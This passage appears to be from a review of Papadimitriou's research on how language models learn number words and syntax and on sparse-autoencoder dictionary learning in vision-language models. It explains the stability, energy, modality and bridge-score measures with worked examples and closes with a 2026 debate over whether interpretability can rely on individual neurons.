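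One of Papadimitriou's studies seemed to reveal such a gap. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) used ten puzzles about number words from linguistics olympiads, where school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Number words usually leave their arithmetic implicit. "Twenty-three" means 20 + 3, but the Bengali for 29 means 30 − 1. The team replaced the words with invented ones so that models couldn't rely on memory. OpenAI's o1-mini and a small DeepSeek model could not solve the puzzles consistently. When the researchers added plus and times signs, o1-mini solved nearly all of them. Unfamiliar symbols or words for the same operations didn't reliably help. The team concluded that models lacked the human sense that number words contain implicit arithmetic.

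That conclusion is out of date for the best models. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a few dozen examples from each of six invented number systems and asked it to name 500 new numbers. They found errors in only two of the systems and traced them to bugs in their own materials. Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had done poorly. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, reported that the jury of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad gave Opus 4.8 a score of 79.5, above the lowest gold-medal score of 70, though that year's set had no number puzzle. Majmudar and Filatova (2025), in *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?*, found that the full-size o1 already averaged 50% on two number puzzles from the hardest level of the UK olympiad, against 16% for the contestants.

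The difference in how much data people and models need has held up better. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested it on rules that children master with very little direct evidence. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", not the first. Sentences that would teach a child this make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, and Chomsky's followers infer that children must start with some knowledge of syntax. Models did better than chance on four phenomena of this kind after 10 million words, within the range of what a young child hears. But they improved less efficiently than children do as the amount of text grew. Building in extra biases improved their grammar in general but didn't consistently help with these four phenomena.

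Suzuki and Sugawara reply to the insulationists that a model can be useful without resembling people. They compare language models to Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a grid of counters that move whenever too few of their neighbours are of their own type. The counters end up segregated even when the threshold is only a third. This undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't explain any real city. Similarly, a model that learns language without a supposedly essential bias undermines the claim that learning requires it. This is the best defence of the crossing-language result, and it would hold even if Ziv and colleagues are right, because it doesn't depend on models sharing human preferences.

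Using models to explain why human languages look the way they do is more ambitious, and it requires some likeness between models and people. Papadimitriou finds it in information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. Neither GPT-2 nor a person listening to speech has access to the words ahead, so both should find a language easier when related words are near each other, despite their other differences. The window results in English fit this well. So does part of the nine-language study, where GPT-2 showed no general preference for real text over fully reversed text, since reversal keeps neighbouring words together. But shuffling a whole sentence damages locality far more than swapping adjacent words does, and it didn't make GPT-2 prefer real text more consistently. If the lack of access to later words is the cause, distance should matter less to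 a model such as BERT, which has access to the words on both sides. Kallini and colleagues used only GPT-2, so they couldn't check this.

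## Finding stable concepts in vision and vision-language models

At Harvard, Papadimitriou applied dictionary learning to vision and vision-language models. Unlike probing, which can find only what a researcher has thought to label, dictionary learning needs no labels. A program searches for a set of directions from which it can rebuild a model's embeddings, and people then interpret each direction. But two runs of the same search can produce very different directions, which makes it doubtful that either set describes the model.

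### Rebuilding embeddings from a few concepts

Researchers call each direction a concept and the full set a dictionary. Take a toy model with three numbers per embedding and a dictionary of four concepts:

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0, 0) |
| "bus" | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| "kitchen" | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |
| "dog" | (0.6, −0.8, 0) |

The embedding (0.5, 0.8, 0.6) is 0.5 times "red" plus 1 times "bus", so it might belong to a photo of a red bus. The multipliers are the concepts' activations, and "kitchen" and "dog" have an activation of zero. People name the concepts afterward by looking at the images or captions that activate each one most.

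Put the embeddings in the rows of a matrix $A$, the concepts in the rows of $D$ and the activations in $Z$. The task is then

$$\min_{Z,D}\ \lVert A - ZD\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero activations in each row of } Z.$$

The program minimises the total squared error of the reconstruction. Without the limit $k$, it could rebuild any embedding from a meaningless mixture of hundreds of concepts, because it has thousands to choose from.

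A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns the dictionary and the activations together. It computes

$$Z = \Pi_k(AW + b),$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$. The first step gives every concept a score for every embedding. In the most common design, TopK, the operator $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ highest scores for each embedding and replaces the others with zero.

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which Papadimitriou co-authored, compared SAEs with older kinds of dictionary learning on four large vision models. With the same number of active concepts, the SAEs rebuilt the embeddings more accurately but were much less repeatable.

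### What a stability of 0.5 means

To compare two dictionaries, the team paired each concept in one with a concept in the other, chose the pairing with the highest total similarity, and took the average. For dictionaries of $c$ concepts, all of length 1,

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\left(D_i, D'_{\pi(i)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is a way of pairing them up. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two concepts point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Here are two invented cases with four pairs each:

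| Pair | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| **Stability** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

In case A, the second run found two of the four original concepts again and replaced the other two. In case B, it found none of the original concepts, only four that loosely resembled them.

TopK SAEs scored about 0.5 on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, across four runs that differed only in their random seed. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues took this to mean that half the concepts stay the same between runs and half are new, as in case A, but the average can't show that. Their illustration looks more like case B, since the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of 0.58 with its counterpart in another.

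### Keeping concepts near the data

A standard SAE can place a concept anywhere in the embedding space, including in directions where no real image falls. *Archetypal SAE* confines every concept to the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of real embeddings. The convex hull of three points on a page, for example, is the triangle between them. A concept could therefore be 60% of one image's embedding plus 40% of another's.

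Doing this exactly would require a weight for every combination of concept and data point, and the team had more than 100 million data points. They used 32,000 cluster centres instead. The hull of the centres is smaller than the hull of the data, so they also let each concept stray a little. In this relaxed version,

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert\Lambda\rVert_2^2 \le \delta,$$

where $C$ holds the cluster centres, each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the permitted straying. On DINOv2, with 2,000 concepts, the relaxed version was about as accurate as TopK and about as repeatable as convex NMF, one of the older methods:

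| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The convex hull may not explain all of the agreement between runs. In the team's pseudocode, every concept starts exactly on a cluster centre. If the runs shared the same centres in the same order, they began with identical dictionaries, which could account for some of their similarity at the end.

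A dictionary can be repeatable and still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also built two benchmarks. The first uses models that sort images into classes, whose last layer has one direction per class. It measures how close, on average, the nearest concept is to each direction. With 32,000 concepts, the loosest relaxed version scored 0.56 on ConvNeXt, 0.62 on ResNet and 0.50 on ViT, three widely used image classifiers, while TopK scored 0.17, 0.31 and 0.29. TopK could score higher when dictionaries were small. With 512 concepts on ConvNeXt, it scored 0.17 and the same relaxed version scored 0.12.

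The second benchmark consists of twelve sets of artificial collages, each showing four objects, such as gems, from a set of 9 to 20. A good dictionary should have one concept per object that is active exactly when the object is present. TopK reached 81–83% accuracy, depending on the vision model, and the relaxed version reached 94–96%. This difference is larger than it looks because, in a set of 20 objects, each object is missing from about 80% of the collages, so a concept that never activates would already score about 80%. However, the team set the number of concepts to the true number of objects, which is unknown for ordinary photographs.

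### Trusting only the heavily used concepts

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) instead left the SAE unconstrained and examined which of its concepts were unstable. Papadimitriou was the first author, with Su and Fel as equal contributors. They studied OpenAI's CLIP, Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2, and Apple's AIMv2, using 600,000 embeddings of photographs and captions from COCO, a standard dataset. They used a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch, so one embedding can have more active concepts than another.

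Five SAEs with 4,096 concepts each, trained on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different seeds, had an average stability of only 0.16. The team then calculated each concept's energy, its average activation over the data:

$$\text{Energy}_i = \mathbb{E}[z_i].$$

A concept with an activation of 0.3 in half of all embeddings has an energy of 0.15, while one with an activation of 0.8 in one embedding out of a hundred has an energy of 0.008. In each run, 512 concepts accounted for about 99% of the total energy. When the team compared only the top 512 from each run, stability rose to 0.92.

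For SigLIP2, at least, the two figures together show that the average reflects an extreme form of case A, in which a small set of concepts appears in every run and the many others barely match between runs. If 512 pairs have a similarity of 0.92, they contribute 0.115 to an average over 4,096 pairs, so the other 3,584 have an average similarity of no more than about 0.05.

The high-energy concepts included "red" and "two women". The rare ones included yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, which make sense to a human reader but help with so few reconstructions that an SAE may or may not learn them. The team also varied the ratio of images to captions in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5. This changed how many image and text concepts the SAEs found, but the high-energy concepts stayed much the same. The evidence for this similarity is a set of two-dimensional maps, which is weaker than a stability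 score.

Filtering by energy requires no further training and works on any existing SAE. But it discards seven-eighths of the dictionary, so it doesn't help researchers study rare concepts such as yaks. The archetypal constraint is meant to make the whole dictionary repeatable, including rare concepts, but it works only if real concepts lie close to weighted averages of data points. The two papers' results don't show which method is better, because one team used image patches, while the other used whole images and captions, far less data and a dictionary twice the size. Nobody has reported whether the unstable half of the DINOv2 dictionary is also its low-energy part.

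Energy measures how much the SAE relies on a concept to rebuild an embedding. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe high-energy concepts as the ones the model uses, but showing this would take an intervention, as with the subjecthood probes. For example, they could remove a concept and check whether the model still matches images to the right captions. They also didn't train an SAE on a model with random weights, which would have shown how much of the stable core comes from the photographs and captions themselves.

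### One encoding or two?

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. A natural guess is that both would activate the same concepts. To check, the team calculated a modality score for each concept, the share of its activation that comes from images:

$$\text{Modality}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}.$$

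A concept with an average activation of 0.02 on images and 0.38 on captions scores 0.02/0.40 = 0.05, which makes it a text concept. In all four models, most concepts scored close to 0 or 1, and these concepts accounted for nearly all the energy.

In a second test, the team used each concept's direction to sort embeddings into images and captions. For many concepts, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, this worked little better than chance, even though the same concepts were active for only one kind of input. It would have worked almost perfectly if the direction encoded the difference between images and captions.

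Both results can be true because the SAE limits the number of active concepts. Suppose 10 out of 100 captions score 0.45 on a concept, while the scores of the other 90 captions and of 100 images are both spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.38. The best dividing line between captions and images classifies 110 of the 200 correctly, or 55%, so the direction is nearly neutral. Now suppose the SAE keeps a concept active only if its score is at least about 0.40. This concept will be active for those ten captions and no images, so its modality score will be exactly 0 even though its direction barely separates captions from images.

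So how do the models connect an image to its caption? Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for pairs of concepts that link the two. Their bridge score for image concept $i$ and text concept $j$ is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \times \cos(D_i, D_j),$$

where the average runs over matching images and captions. Imagine four such matches, in which the image concept "surfboard" has activations of 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0:

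| Text concept | Activations | Average product | Cosine | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "surfing" | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.175 | 0.40 | 0.070 |
| "a man" | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| "kitchen" | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

"A man" appears alongside the surfboard as often as "surfing" does, but it points in an unrelated direction, so the bridge is weak. In the real data, a surfboard concept for images was linked to a cluster of related text concepts. The team released VLM-Explore, an interactive tool for following such links. The score favours high-energy concepts because the average product grows with how often and how strongly both concepts are active, even if they are unrelated.

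In its news story about the work, the Kempner Institute asked whether a model has one encoding for "chair" or separate ones for pictures of chairs and text about them. It answered that the team had found two, in "distinct internal structures" joined by bridges. This fairly describes which concepts are active when, but it overstates the separation in the embedding space. The paper reports that many directions barely separate images from text, and that the SAE's cutoff can make these directions look specific to images or text. The two kinds of input still aren't fully merged, since captions are on average closer to other captions than to images, and many of the highest-energy concepts separate the two almost perfectly. The news story also suggests that the finding could help engineers merge separate image and text models, which the study didn't test.

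### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

Some of Papadimitriou's co-authors have since questioned the assumptions behind SAEs in *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a paper later accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The team, which included Fel, pointed out that an SAE treats each token in a text as independent of the ones before it and assumes that about the same number of concepts are enough at every position. Neither assumption fits language models. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations, and the activations became more complex as the text went on.

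They tested the consequences on sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Grouping the words by their SAE activations gave the misleading reading, with "the old man" as a phrase. They then built an alternative that first separates out the part of each activation that is predictable from context. Grouping the words by that part gave the correct reading, and the method reconstructed the activations about as accurately as standard SAEs.

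This criticism applies only partly to the vision-language study. Each photograph or caption there has a single embedding, and the embeddings have no order, so there is no earlier context to ignore. But the criticism does apply to the limit on active concepts. Lubana and colleagues proved that if embeddings vary in at least as many ways as the number of concepts allowed, an accurate SAE must sometimes assign different sets of concepts to nearby embeddings. Some of the rare concepts that change from run to run could be fragments produced this way, which energy filtering would hide but not explain.

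In 2026 several researchers argued that interpretability might not need learned dictionaries. SAEs became popular because single neurons, the individual units of a network, seemed to respond to jumbles of unrelated things. In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was largely a misreading, though he presented the idea as a working hypothesis. He estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that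 a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE concepts.

Neurons have the advantage of being stable. They are part of the model, so two researchers who study the same model study the same neurons, whatever random seeds they use.

How much neurons simplify the interpretation of models is still disputed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal (who had also worked on *Archetypal SAE*) and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model and increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) then allowed the same 2.9% increase in error for 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. According to *Media Monitor* (2026),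 a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Christopher Potts, a co-author of the impossible-languages study, considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the argument may not extend to the embeddings that Papadimitriou studied. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the vectors that carry information between a language model's layers, but not in its neurons. Those vectors have to hold more features than they have numbers, so the features are stored as directions that are almost at right angles. The embedding of a photograph or a caption is more like such a vector than like a set of neurons, and there is no reason to expect its individual numbers to match single concepts. Finding out what an embedding contains still requires searching for directions and checking that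 a second search finds the same ones.
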